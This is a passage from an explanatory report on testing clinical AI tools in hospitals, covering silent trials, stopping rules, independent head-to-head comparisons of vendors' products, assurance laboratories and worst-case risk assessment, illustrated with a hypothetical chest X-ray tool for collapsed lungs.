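Suppose the tool finds 12 of 17 cases on the fifth scanner model, or 71%, with an interval from 47% to 87%. The interval excludes 92%, but a tool with a true sensitivity of 92% on every model has about a 5% chance of doing this badly on at least one of six. The hospital should therefore treat the result as a good reason to collect more cases from that scanner, and keep the tool off it in the meantime. Waiting does little harm if a radiologist reads every image anyway.

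A subgroup with very few sick patients can produce a meaningless estimate with a narrow confidence interval. Dutta and colleagues report results for 1,397 obstetric inpatients, only one of whom had sepsis under each of two definitions. The AUROC was 0.04 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.05) under one definition and 0.80 (0.78 to 0.81) under the other. The intervals are narrow because the calculation resampled the 1,396 patients without sepsis but had only one patient with sepsis to compare them with. Hospitals reading subgroup results should check the number of sick patients before the confidence interval.

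### The silent trial

A test on stored images does not show whether the tool will work once it is connected to the hospital's systems. The next step is a silent trial, in which the tool runs on live data and the hospital records its outputs without showing them to clinicians. *High Time for Pathology AI* explains that such a trial can reveal technical faults, delays and incompatible data as well as diagnostic errors. For instance, the X-ray tool might never receive images from the portable machines because those images reach the archive by a different route, and a stored test set assembled by hand would not reveal this.

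The study at Mass General Brigham was a silent trial and is a good example for other hospitals to follow. The hospitals retrained Epic's model on about 250,000 encounters from early 2023, then ran it from March to August 2024 with the version and settings fixed and the scores hidden. The researchers calculated beforehand how many patients they needed. They also checked performance each week for drift and found none.

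Nine hospitals tested the model before nurses received any alerts. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, it found 82% of patients who met the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis. It also flagged 21% of all encounters, or about 250 patients a day across the nine hospitals, and almost nine in ten of those patients did not have sepsis. The median warning time was 3.4 hours.

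The researchers also checked whether the model's performance depended on doctors already suspecting sepsis. Performance changed little when they kept only scores from before the first order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. But when they kept only scores from before the first lactate test, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 for Sepsis-3. In their discussion, they report no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognised sepsis, which seems generous because a lactate order is often the first sign that a doctor is worried.

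*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a similar test by an NHS team, which first ran its X-ray software in "shadow mode" and used the findings to choose the software's settings and prepare the safety documents. The team reviewed the outputs afterwards, using anonymised data. That is reasonable for a service evaluation, but it means nobody could act if the software detected something the radiologist had missed. For collapsed lungs, the hospital should decide in advance how to handle such findings. A second radiologist could check any alert that contradicts the finished report within a day. At 10,000 X-rays a year, the example tool would produce about 19 false alerts a week, which would take perhaps half an hour a week to check.

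*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, cites a study by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found no formal guidance on silent trials in healthcare and wide differences in how researchers run and report them. A silent trial cannot show how people will respond to a tool's alerts. Radiologists may ignore the tool after two weeks in which five out of six alerts were wrong, and the hospital will learn this only by switching the alerts on.

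### Going live with a stopping rule

Starting in one department, with staff who know the tool is new, limits the harm from problems the earlier tests missed. The hospital then needs to keep checking whether performance changes. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for heart-imaging AI, recommends deciding beforehand what drop in performance will trigger action, looking for the cause before attempting a fix, and repeating all the original tests after any change to the model. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* adds that monitoring needs a named owner and "stop rules", and that many institutions have no lasting arrangement for it.

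The number of alerts is the easiest measure to watch. If the hospital takes 200 chest X-rays a week, the example tool should raise about 23 alerts. With only chance variation, the weekly count will almost always fall between 10 and 37, so a count outside those limits needs investigating. This method is called a control chart, and factories use it to spot machines going out of adjustment. If a software update on the scanners doubled the false alarm rate to 20%, the weekly count would rise to about 43 and probably exceed the upper limit in the first week.

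The same chart is almost useless for detecting missed collapsed lungs. If sensitivity dropped from 92% to 72%, the expected count would fall from 23.3 alerts a week to 22.5, which is too small a change to notice. To detect such a drop, hospital staff have to check whether the tool flagged the first X-ray each time a radiologist or a CT scan establishes that an emergency patient had a collapsed lung.

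A workable stopping rule would be to divide confirmed collapses into consecutive blocks of 50 and switch the tool off if it misses ten or more in a block. This would happen in fewer than 1% of blocks if the tool's sensitivity were still 92%, but in more than 90% if it had fallen to 72%. At four collapses a week, each block takes about three months, which is slow but much faster than waiting for a complaint. The hospital should switch the tool off at once if there is a technical fault, such as a missing feed from one scanner.

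Other tools take longer to check. A readmission score predicts what will happen over 30 days, so its errors take at least a month to appear. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests using an earlier outcome as a "canary", for example by tracking how well a model of 30-day survival predicts survival at five days.

### What a local test misses

Some conditions are too rare for any single hospital to test. If an unusual kind of collapse appears on 1 in 5,000 X-rays, a test of 5,000 X-rays has a 37% chance of including none and will otherwise usually include one or two. Testing the tool on such cases requires gathering them from many hospitals or altering images in a laboratory.

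A local test also covers only the period in which it took place, so it doesn't cover next year's scanners or next year's version of the tool. It provides no useful evidence about how the tool would perform if someone deliberately tampered with an X-ray, because ordinary patients don't do this.

Once clinicians see the alerts, the tool becomes harder to evaluate because it affects the outcomes that the hospital uses to judge it. Suppose 100 patients are heading for sepsis, the model flags 60, and early treatment prevents sepsis in 20 of those. The records will show 80 patients with sepsis, of whom the model flagged 40. Its sensitivity appears to have dropped from 60% to 50%, and the 20 prevented cases look like false alarms. A hospital that switched the model off in response would lose a tool that was preventing sepsis. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* analyses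 this distortion using two quantities that hospitals seldom know precisely: how much more likely an alert makes treatment, and how often the treatment prevents the bad outcome.

Alerts can also make a model look better than it is. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as septic only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a borderline patient, that patient becomes a confirmed case and the alert counts as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, since all four health systems were using the alerts during the study. This is less of a concern because the share of patients with sepsis didn't change after the new model arrived, and staff had already been receiving alerts from the old one. Running both versions without showing staff the alerts would have been a cleaner test, but the hospitals depended on the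 alerts for patient care.

A similar problem arises with the X-ray tool when a radiologist sees the alert before writing the report. If the hospital then uses the report as the correct diagnosis, it is partly comparing the tool with itself. The figures from the silent trial don't have this problem, so they are worth keeping as a baseline. After launch, the audit needs readers who cannot see the alerts.

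### Whether to keep testing, and at what cost

Traditionally, a model is first tested on the developer's own data and then on patients from elsewhere, which is called external validation. Studies of whether the model helps patients should follow but rarely do, so external validation is usually the last test before a tool reaches most of its users. *All models are local* (2023) argues for replacing external validation with recurring local validation, in which each hospital tests a tool before launch and keeps testing it for as long as it is in use.

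The sepsis results support much of the case for local testing. Four health systems needed four different thresholds for the same product, and a fifth could not have learned from an external study which one to choose. Retraining strengthens the case because hospitals that train the model on their own patients end up running slightly different models, so a good result in Cleveland is weaker evidence about the model in Boston.

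But "replace" goes too far. *From bedside to bench* (2026) agrees that no tool is ever fully validated, yet considers external validation essential for any tool that will be used outside the place where it was built. A hospital can't test every product on the market, and published results from elsewhere let it reject the weak ones with little effort. The Michigan study of 2021 gave hundreds of hospitals a reason to examine a model they were already using, without any work on their part. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* takes a sensible middle position, that a single institution can move from a test on its stored data to a silent trial and then to live use, but external validation becomes particularly important for a tool that others will use too.

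The most serious objection is the time this takes. If two radiologists each spend one minute on each of 5,000 X-rays, the reading takes 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. Testing six scanner models would take 1,000 hours, and repeating the tests would take another 1,000 each year. The hospital can save most of this time by finding the confirmed collapsed lungs and having the panel read those X-rays along with a random sample of the rest. Because this sample contains far too high a share of sick patients, the hospital must then calculate the positive predictive value from its true prevalence. Searching for collapsed lungs that everyone missed would still take many hours.

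NHS staff interviewed for Health Education England's *Local validation* doubted that every site could sustain local testing. They also warned that clinicians may not welcome being "gatekeepers" for AI, particularly without specialist training. Some suggested handing the work to clinical scientists or a central body.

Many larger hospitals could afford to run a full test before launch and another after any change of scanner, scanner software or tool version, with only the alert counts and case follow-up in between. Repeating the full test every year is harder to justify if nothing has changed and the follow-up shows nothing unusual.

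### How many hospitals test their tools

Most American hospitals that use predictive AI report testing it on their own data, although the surveys provide little information about how well they do it. In a study published in Health Affairs in January 2025, Paige Nong and colleagues analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Healthcare Dive reported that 61% of those had tested the models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested for bias, meaning different performance in different groups of patients. Hospitals were most likely to test models that predict risks for inpatients and less likely to test those for outpatient follow-up or billing.

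In the 2024 round of the survey, 71% of hospitals with predictive AI had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 63% a year earlier, according to ONC. The figure rises to 82% if it includes hospitals that had tested only some or a few. Another 15% answered "don't know", which is worrying because the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's computer systems. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, which uses the same data, puts the share that kept monitoring after launch at 58%.

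The averages conceal a wide gap between hospitals. These are ONC's figures for 2024, as shares of the hospitals that use predictive AI.

| Type of hospital | Tested all or most models for accuracy | Tested all or most for bias | Monitored all or most after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
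| Not critical access | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |

Belonging to a health system matters more than size. The share of independent hospitals that tested fell three points from 44% in 2023, but only about 170 independent hospitals in the sample used predictive AI, so that change could be chance. The 35-point gap between independent and system hospitals is too large to be chance, though part of it may come from the wording of the question, which covered data from "your hospital or health system". A hospital could truthfully answer yes if its system's main hospital had run the test on different scanners.

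Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with high operating margins, and those able to build their own models, were more likely to test. In McDill (2025), *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, Nong said that other hospitals tend to buy products "off the shelf" that may not suit their patients.

A newer report sounds more encouraging. UPMC Enterprises' *Validation and Trust* (2026) reports that 92% of organisations evaluate outside vendors' AI tools before using them. The finding comes from a survey of 25 executives by UPMC, a large health system based in Pittsburgh, and the research firm KLAS. Even if they were a random sample of health systems, the confidence interval would run from 75% to 98%. "Evaluate" also covers anything from formal test cases to a limited pilot. Healthcare Innovation's *Survey* reported that only 11 of the 25 said they had a data platform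 or other environment where they could test such tools, and that some found testing difficult when the AI was embedded in a vendor's larger system. UPMC's summary of the findings promotes a testing platform that UPMC built.

*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) used survey responses from 2,203 hospitals and found that 81% of American hospitals used some form of AI in 2025, and 55% used it to help interpret medical images. Many of these hospitals are too small for the test described here. A hospital that takes 3,000 chest X-rays a year, with 2% showing a collapsed lung, would need 20 months to gather 100 cases even if it had only one scanner model, and by then the vendor might well have replaced version 4.2. The practical option for such a hospital is to share the testing with others.

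## Testing by independent parties

Shared testing is most useful when somebody runs several vendors' products on the same patients, because hospitals can then compare them directly. Researchers have done this on a large scale for diabetic retinopathy (damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness) and on a smaller scale for chest X-rays.

### What head-to-head tests have found

*Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study* (Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues, 2021) tested seven algorithms from five companies on 311,604 images of 23,724 American veterans in Seattle and Atlanta. Each company sent its software on a workstation that ran without an internet connection and had no access to the human grades. Every algorithm either had regulatory approval or was in clinical use somewhere. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86% and specificity from 60% to 84%.

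Some of the low sensitivity reflects a strict standard. The veterans' health service refers patients with any retinopathy, while many other services refer only those with moderate or worse disease, so missing a single tiny lesion counted as an error here. But in a sample that specialists had regraded, one algorithm also missed 26% of the most advanced cases, while the service's own graders missed none. The published figures imply that the algorithm missed 11 of 43 cases, so its true miss rate could be about 15% to 40%.

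These algorithms are now more than five years old. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) gives a better picture of recent products. It compared eight products on about 1.2 million images from 202,886 consecutive visits to England's national eye screening programme in north-east London. The software would check the images first, and human graders would look only at the patients it flagged.

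| Product | Sensitivity for disease needing referral | False alarms among other patients | Visits that still need a human grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt 3.0.0 | 98.2% | 39.8% | 48.5% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 60.1% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI 2.3 | 89.8% | 25.5% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi 2.0 | 87.2% | 44.0% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% | 22.8% |
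| Retmarker | 83.7% | 24.6% | 32.7% |

No product is best on every measure, but a buyer can still rule out some on accuracy. At the thresholds tested, EyeArt found more disease than Eyecheckup AI and raised fewer false alarms. OphtAI also beat DRISTi on both measures, and Remidio and MONA each beat Retmarker. Buyers can't make these comparisons from vendors' brochures, because each vendor reports results on different patients.

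The screening programme expects human graders to exceed 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Only Remidio met both thresholds. Rudnicka and colleagues accept lower specificity from software because a false alarm takes up a grader's time rather than a hospital appointment. Most of the missed disease was milder, and every product found at least 95.8% of cases at the most advanced stage.

*Comparison of Commercial AI Software Performance for Radiograph Lung Nodule Detection* (van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues, 2024) reported the first results of Project AIR, a Dutch-led scheme for comparing products already on the European market. The team gathered images from seven Dutch hospitals. They tested seven products for detecting lung nodules on the chest X-rays of 386 patients, and a chest radiologist determined the correct answers from CT scans. Four of the seven had a higher AUROC (0.86 to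 0.93) than the average of 17 human readers (0.81), and the other three showed no clear difference. Two further products estimated children's bone age about as accurately as human readers did.

An AUROC doesn't depend on the alert threshold, so a hospital can't use these results to estimate how many nodules a product would miss at its factory setting. A newer comparison suggests that miss rates vary widely between products. Hall (2026), in *Comparative Radiology Study Reveals 'Significant Variability' with AI CXR Software*, describes a test of chest X-ray software from seven manufacturers on a cohort of 5,235. Sensitivity for lung cancer ranged from 20.8% to 77.8%. All were commercial products for the same task, and a hospital choosing from brochures could have picked one at either end of that range.

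### Products that stay away

Vendors can decline to take part in these tests, and most of those invited to the two eye studies did.

| Comparison | Approached | Took part | Share | Results by product name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 23 companies | 5 | 22% | No |
| Project AIR | 17 products | 9 | 53% | Yes |
| Rudnicka and colleagues | 25 vendors | 8 | 32% | Yes |

If vendors of weak products are more likely to avoid independent testing, the tested products will look better than the market as a whole. Suppose 20 vendors each sell a tool that detects collapsed lungs. Ten of the tools have a sensitivity of 92% and ten have 75%, so the market average is 83.5%. Vendors enter eight of the better tools and two of the weaker ones in a comparison. The published average is 88.6%, while the ten absent tools average 78.4%. A headline such as "AI finds 89% of collapsed lungs" would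 overstate the average sensitivity of the market, and overstate that of the absent tools even more.

This bias doesn't affect the results for individual products, so a hospital whose tool took part can use that tool's figures as they stand. Other hospitals learn very little from the average, and in this example the chance that such a hospital owns a weak tool has risen from 50% to 80%.

Real absences are harder to interpret, because vendors have several reasons to decline. Fajtl, Welikala and colleagues, who set up the English study, list vendors' reasons for withdrawing in *Methodology for independent evaluation of algorithms for automated analysis of medical images* (2024). Some could not deliver the software within six months, some had products that didn't produce a retinopathy-specific result, and others were not confident that their product would perform well on the London images. A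 London hospital would have wanted to know which vendors gave that last reason. Rudnicka and colleagues add that the eight vendors that took part may have trained their software on populations similar to London's, which would also inflate the results.

Lee and colleagues agreed beforehand to hide which company made which algorithm, hoping that more companies would join. There is little sign that this worked, since both comparisons that named products attracted a larger share of the companies they approached, although the English vendors also had a possible national contract to win. Secrecy also made the results much less useful to clinics, because a clinic using any of the five companies' algorithms couldn't tell whether its own was the one that missed a quarter of the advanced cases. Three of the companies, the makers of EyeArt, OphtAI and Retmarker, later took part in England, but nobody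 outside the American study can tell whether one of them made that algorithm.

Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025), in *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices*, compare publishing results without vendors' names to a cancer trial that finds a drug effective but doesn't name it. They want testers to admit only companies that agree in advance to be named, and to publish the list of everyone invited. Four of the nine authors also worked on the English study, so they are recommending their own method. The rule is still a good one, because buyers can see which companies didn't take part and ask them why. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists in Europe ramp up testing of AI*, Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest that radiology departments may one day refuse to buy from vendors that avoid such comparisons. A single hospital can already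 ask a vendor, before signing, which independent comparisons it declined to join.

### What makes a tester independent

Vendors' brochures often describe a product as "independently validated", which can mean that the vendor paid a university to run the vendor's own test. A hospital can check how independent the test was by asking who funded it, where the data came from, whether the results were published, and whether the model was tuned for the test.

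A tester that depends on vendors for its income has a reason to please them, even if nobody asks it to change a result. The English study avoided this problem because the NHS and two charities, the Health Foundation and Wellcome, paid for it and had no part in the design or analysis. A vendor-funded test can still be useful, but the contract should set the fee and the protocol before the test starts and give the vendor no say over the conclusion.

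The choice of test cases can decide the result. The London team included every consecutive visit over two years, even those with poor images or photographs that weren't of the retina. A vendor choosing the cases could drop the blurred images and still accurately describe the rest as "images of diagnostic quality". The tester also has to know that nobody trained a product on the test images. Rudnicka and colleagues state that no vendor had. This matters because NEC, which makes one of the eight products, also supplies the database in which the London programme stores its images.

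Publication rights matter most when the result is bad. If a vendor can veto publication, hospitals will see only the good results, just as they do when vendors keep weak products out of testing. The agreement therefore has to bind the vendor before the vendor sees any scores.

Tuning is the hardest of the four to rule out, because vendors need some information about the test. Without it, their software may fail for trivial reasons, such as an unexpected file format. The London team gave each vendor 6,268 sample images from earlier patients, without the grades, and then checked that the software produced the same outputs on the study's server as on the vendor's own machines. Vendors could use the samples to fix installation faults but not to train a model on the grades.

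Repeated testing on the same cases weakens this protection even if the vendor never sees them. Imagine ten versions of the X-ray tool, each with a true sensitivity of 85% but each missing different patients. If the vendor submits all ten to a test with 100 collapsed lungs and advertises the best score, that score will be about 90% through luck alone. Project AIR keeps its test images confidential so it can reuse them, and *Lung nodule detection on X-ray* (Besouw, 2024) invites earlier participants to submit updated versions to a follow-up round. Retesting is valuable because vendors have changed their software since the published tests. The scheme will need to limit the number of attempts or publish the results of all of them, and to add new cases from time to time.

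### How much a tester can see

A tester's conclusions also depend on what the vendor lets the tester examine. Owotogbe and colleagues, whose breakdown of a robustness claim was used earlier, distinguish three levels of access. The last two columns show how these levels apply to the X-ray tool.

| Access | What the tester has | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Permission to submit images and read the outputs | Sensitivity and specificity on each scanner model it has images from | Why the tool fails, or whether a determined attacker could fool it |
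| White-box | The model's learned numbers and internal calculations as well | How the tool withstands attacks designed with knowledge of its workings, and whether it responds to features such as chest drains | Whether the test patients were also in the training data |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data and the vendor's internal results | Whether the vendor tested on separate patients, set its limits in advance and reported its failures | How the tool performs on scanners that nobody has tested |

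Black-box access is enough to measure the figure a hospital most needs. All three head-to-head comparisons produced their results without examining the products' inner workings. A tester therefore doesn't need the trade secrets that a vendor may cite when refusing an outside test. The tester does need access to the tool's scores, though, to check calibration.

If the tester sends images to the vendor's own servers, the vendor can keep them and could change the model during the test. Both eye studies prevented this by running fixed copies of the software on machines without an internet connection.

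White-box access is mainly useful for adversarial tests, because surviving only black-box attacks is weaker evidence of robustness. Testers can use the development records to check other things, such as whether the 92% in the brochure was the vendor's only result or the best of several.

In an October 2026 study, Owotogbe and colleagues tried to establish what a robustness audit should contain. Unlike a test, an audit in their sense requires the auditor to judge whether all the available evidence supports a particular claim and to state the limits of that judgement. They screened 2,890 publications, kept 74, and derived 43 requirements from them. They then asked 128 practitioners to rate each requirement. About 81% of the 5,504 ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree", and 41 of the 43 requirements received strong support. The practitioners' comments led them to add a 44th, on external components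 and suppliers.

That last requirement is important for hospitals. A note-writing tool may depend on another company's language model, and the X-ray tool depends on the software that processes the scanner's images. An auditor who examines only the vendor's model would miss a failure that starts in that language model or image-processing software. This requirement is also the only one that nobody has rated, because it came out of the survey itself.

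The researchers have not tried any of the requirements in a real audit. High agreement in a survey is weak evidence that they would work, because few professionals will disagree that an audit should define its scope or record its limitations. The survey can't show whether an auditor who followed all 44 would find the fifth scanner model's 72% sensitivity, or how long the work would take. For now a hospital can use the list to look for gaps in an audit report from a vendor, but it shouldn't treat meeting all 44 requirements as a pass.

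### The American proposal for assurance laboratories

The eye studies and Project AIR were research projects, but Nigam Shah and colleagues (2024) proposed a permanent arrangement for the United States in *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories*, published in the medical journal JAMA. Shah's co-authors included officials from the FDA and ONC and leaders of the Coalition for Health AI, which publishes the voluntary model card. They argued that there was plenty of guidance on evaluating medical AI but no national mechanism for applying it. They proposed a public-private network of laboratories that would test models by agreed methods, share the reports widely and keep monitoring the models as versions and sites changed.

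The main objection concerned conflicts of interest. Most organisations with enough patient data and expertise to run a laboratory are large hospital groups, and many of these develop AI or partner with companies that do. The coalition's founding members included Microsoft, Google and the Mayo Clinic. In 2024 Republican members of Congress warned that established companies could influence the testing of their smaller competitors' products.

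The coalition responded in October 2024 with a draft certification scheme that would require laboratories to disclose their conflicts of interest. Disclosure helps readers decide how much to trust a report, but it doesn't give a start-up a fair test if the laboratory is a business partner of its rival. A stronger rule would bar a laboratory from testing any product that its owners sell, invest in or compete with, and would let a vendor ask a second laboratory to repeat a disputed test.

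Critics also worried about the burden on small companies, and the English study shows the concern is reasonable. Fajtl and colleagues report that vendors took an average of 121 days to prepare their software and that checking it took another 101. The fastest vendor went from invitation to verified installation in 96 days, and the slowest took 460. Several had built their products to run on remote servers and struggled to make them work offline. The team sent its invitations in May 2022 and published the accuracy results in 2025, by which time a vendor could have replaced its product more than once.

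Much of that delay came from building everything for the first time. Fajtl and colleagues believe that a secure cloud service with a standard connection for all vendors would have avoided many of the problems. A permanent laboratory could spread the cost of such a system over hundreds of tests. It could also save hospitals a lot of time. If 20 hospitals with the same scanner model each had two radiologists read 5,000 X-rays, they would spend over 3,300 hours answering roughly the same question, based on the earlier estimate of 167 hours per hospital.

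A favorable laboratory report might also discourage hospitals from finding their own alert thresholds, which users of Epic's sepsis model had to do. Shah and his co-authors' proposal allows for local differences by tracking models across the sites that use them, but a busy purchasing team may read only the first page of the report.

Federal support for the idea has since weakened. The FDA and ONC officials left the coalition's board in 2024, and the health department's leaders distanced themselves from the coalition in 2025. As of the end of 2026, testing by an assurance laboratory is voluntary, and a vendor can obtain FDA clearance without it. An American hospital should therefore treat a laboratory report as a useful extra, and ask the laboratory the same questions about money, data, publication and tuning that it would ask anyone else.

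### Schemes that don't certify products

In 2024, the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, launched the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox in which a few manufacturers work with the regulator, under supervision, on unsolved problems. The pilot included a generative tool that drafts summaries of radiology reports and a service that monitors hospital AI for falling performance. The regulator wanted to learn what evidence manufacturers should have to provide for such products and where the existing rules don't fit them.

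A vendor that advertises taking part in the Airlock has shown that it is willing to discuss its weak points with a regulator, which is to its credit. But participation does not mean the product passed, and the hospital still has no sensitivity figure for its own scanners. The NHS-funded eye comparison is much closer to what a buyer needs, because the team tested finished products on patients from the service that might use them and published the results by name. The Airlock's lessons may eventually help more hospitals, if they lead to better rules for every manufacturer.

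In the United States, the Joint Commission, which accredits most of the country's hospitals, examines the buyer and not the product. In September 2025 it published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI on the responsible use of AI. The guidance covers seven areas:

- policies and a governance structure
- patient privacy and transparency
- data security
- continuing checks on quality
- confidential reporting of safety incidents
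- assessment of risk and bias
- staff training

In June 2026 the Joint Commission launched a certification for how healthcare organisations govern their AI. It does not certify the AI tools themselves.

Marketing can easily blur the difference between certifying a hospital and validating the AI tools it uses. A vendor might truthfully say that "Joint Commission-certified hospitals" use its X-ray tool even if the tool misses 28% of collapsed lungs on one scanner model. A certified hospital should be better placed to discover this because someone there is responsible for checking. But an assessor who finds a monitoring policy, a committee and a training record has not measured the tool's sensitivity, and a committee can meet regularly without seeing any performance data. A certified hospital is useful to another buyer mainly because it may have test results for the same version and be willing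 to share them.

### When an outside result applies to a particular hospital

An independent test result is easiest to apply to a hospital when the tester used the same product version and threshold, the same scanner models and image-processing software, and similar patients, and tested for the same diagnosis. The diagnosis matters because chest X-ray products often check for many conditions at once. A product's good result for lung nodules in Project AIR is no evidence of how well it detects collapsed lungs.

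The veterans' study shows that the same software can perform differently at two hospitals. The algorithms' negative predictive value, the share of "no disease" results that are correct, was 91% to 98% in Atlanta and 78% to 91% in Seattle. Atlanta's staff routinely widened patients' pupils with eye drops and retook poor photographs, while Seattle's did not routinely use the drops. Human graders could not read the images from 16% of visits in Seattle, compared with 2% in Atlanta. Lee and colleagues conclude that some algorithms may not generalise well.

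These figures don't prove that, although it may be right. About 30% of visits in Seattle called for a referral, because of retinopathy or unreadable images, against 15% in Atlanta. An algorithm with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity at both hospitals would have a negative predictive value of about 96% in Atlanta and 90% in Seattle. A hospital should therefore take sensitivity and specificity from an outside report and recalculate the predictive values from its own prevalence.

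Sensitivity can also differ between groups of patients. MONA detected 90% of referable disease in the London patients under 30 but 76% in those aged 75 or over, probably in part because cataracts and small pupils spoil the images. A clinic for older people should use the 76% figure rather than the overall 84%.

Similar overall results across hospitals can also hide weaker performance on some types of case at one of them. AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch-led study shows AI's accuracy for fracture detection* describes a test of the software RBfracture at three hospitals, with AUROCs of 0.90, 0.91 and 0.95. At one hospital, the software did significantly worse on wrists, hands and fingers, and the researchers concluded that it might need local validation.

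Suppose an independent laboratory has tested version 4.2 of the X-ray tool on four of a hospital's six scanner models, with 200 confirmed collapses on each, and found sensitivities between 91% and 93%. If the test conditions match the hospital's, the hospital needs to run the full test only on the other two models, which cuts the radiologists' reading time from about 1,000 hours to about 330.

For the four models already tested, a quick check is enough to catch a serious mismatch, such as different image-processing software. The hospital could collect 30 confirmed collapses on each model and investigate any model on which the tool misses six or more. A tool with 92% sensitivity would miss that many only about 3% of the time, while one that had fallen to 72% would do so about 88% of the time. At a prevalence of 2%, finding 30 collapses takes about 1,500 X-rays.

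Even with a good laboratory report, the hospital still needs a silent trial and a cautious start on its own wards, because no outside tester can check how the tool connects to the hospital's systems or how its staff respond to it. The laboratory's results also don't carry over to a new version of the tool until somebody has tested that version.

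## Assuming vulnerability when evidence is missing

A hospital may have no evidence of how a tool performs with one of its scanner models, because neither the vendor nor any laboratory has tested that combination and the hospital's own test will take a year. The hospital can then apply the cautious rule mentioned at the start, which is to treat the tool as fragile under every condition for which nobody has shown otherwise, and to limit what staff use it for until somebody does.

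### Where the rule comes from

Security engineers work this way because they can't estimate the likelihood of an attack from historical data. The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) therefore advises manufacturers to assess how easily someone could exploit a weakness. A manufacturer can then either assume the worst case and add suitable controls, or justify a milder assessment. The guidance also recommends assuming that hospital networks are hostile and that an attacker can alter, block or resend anything that passes over them, including the X-ray tool's images.

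The guidance isn't binding, but it helps manufacturers comply with section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which is. Since March 2023, that section has covered new submissions for "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The manufacturer must submit a plan for finding and fixing weaknesses, show that its processes give reasonable assurance of security, and list the software's components. The Congressional Research Service expects many AI devices to qualify. The current guidance, from February 2026, replaced a June 2025 version. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*, reports that the agency updated the references to match its new quality regulation, so a vendor's 2025 security file should need little change. A hospital can ask for the component list, but a vendor can meet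 all these requirements without measuring the tool's sensitivity on the fifth scanner model.

Medical device risk management applies the same idea to ordinary faults. Under the international standard, ISO 14971, manufacturers identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and reduce any risk they consider unacceptable. Likelihood is hard to estimate for software because it doesn't wear out and fail at a steady rate. BSI's *Guidance on the application of ISO 14971 to medical device software* therefore advises judging most software risks on the severity of the harm alone. The FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) goes further and advises manufacturers to assume that a software failure will happen, with a probability of 1, if they can't adequately estimate its probability.

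The Johner Institute, a consultancy, points out that if every failure is assumed to be certain, hardly any software looks acceptably safe. It answers that a failure doesn't always lead to an injury. For example, a program that displays the wrong drug harms a patient only if nobody notices the mistake and the patient reacts badly to the drug. Since the hospital doesn't know how often the tool fails, the assumption lets it focus on what happens to the patient after a failure, which it can largely control.

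### From the assumption to a decision

The hospital starts by writing down the worst outcome it will accept. The FDA likewise recommends that manufacturers set their criteria before they first evaluate a risk. Four steps follow:

1. List the plausible failures.
2. Set a pessimistic figure for the tool's performance.
3. Work out what would happen to patients under each use the hospital might permit.
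4. Choose the most helpful use whose worst case is acceptable.

Suppose a large hospital takes 1,000 chest X-rays a week, 20 of which show a collapsed lung. It will accept at most one collapse a month that no doctor looks for, and no more than an hour's extra wait for any patient. Its list of possible failures might include an untested scanner model, patients who are lying down or rotated, an update that shifts the scores, a broken image feed and a tampered image. Some suspicions may be unfounded for a particular product. Nakamura and colleagues found a chest tube in 45% of the collapses that their software detected and 42% of those it missed, so that software doesn't seem to depend on chest tubes, though another vendor's might.

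For the pessimistic figure, the hospital assumes a sensitivity of 60% instead of the advertised 92%.

| Permitted use | Missed per week at 92% | Missed per week at 60% | What happens to the missed patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists never read unflagged X-rays | 1.6 | 8 | Nobody looks for the collapse unless the patient gets worse |
| Flagged X-rays move to the front, and radiologists read all of them | 1.6 | 8 | The diagnosis comes later |
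| The tool marks images, and radiologists read all of them in the usual order | 1.6 | 8 | The radiologist looks at the usual time, but the missing mark may be falsely reassuring |

The first use fails the hospital's test even if the brochure is right. Limiting unread collapses to one a month requires a sensitivity of nearly 99%, and at the brochure's 92% the hospital would have about seven a month.

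The count overstates the harm somewhat, because missed collapses tend to be small. Of the 38 that the software missed in Tokyo, only one was more than 35 millimetres wide. With the same mix of sizes, eight misses a week would include a large collapse about once every five weeks. But small collapses can also do harm, particularly in patients on a ventilator, who can deteriorate if the diagnosis comes late.

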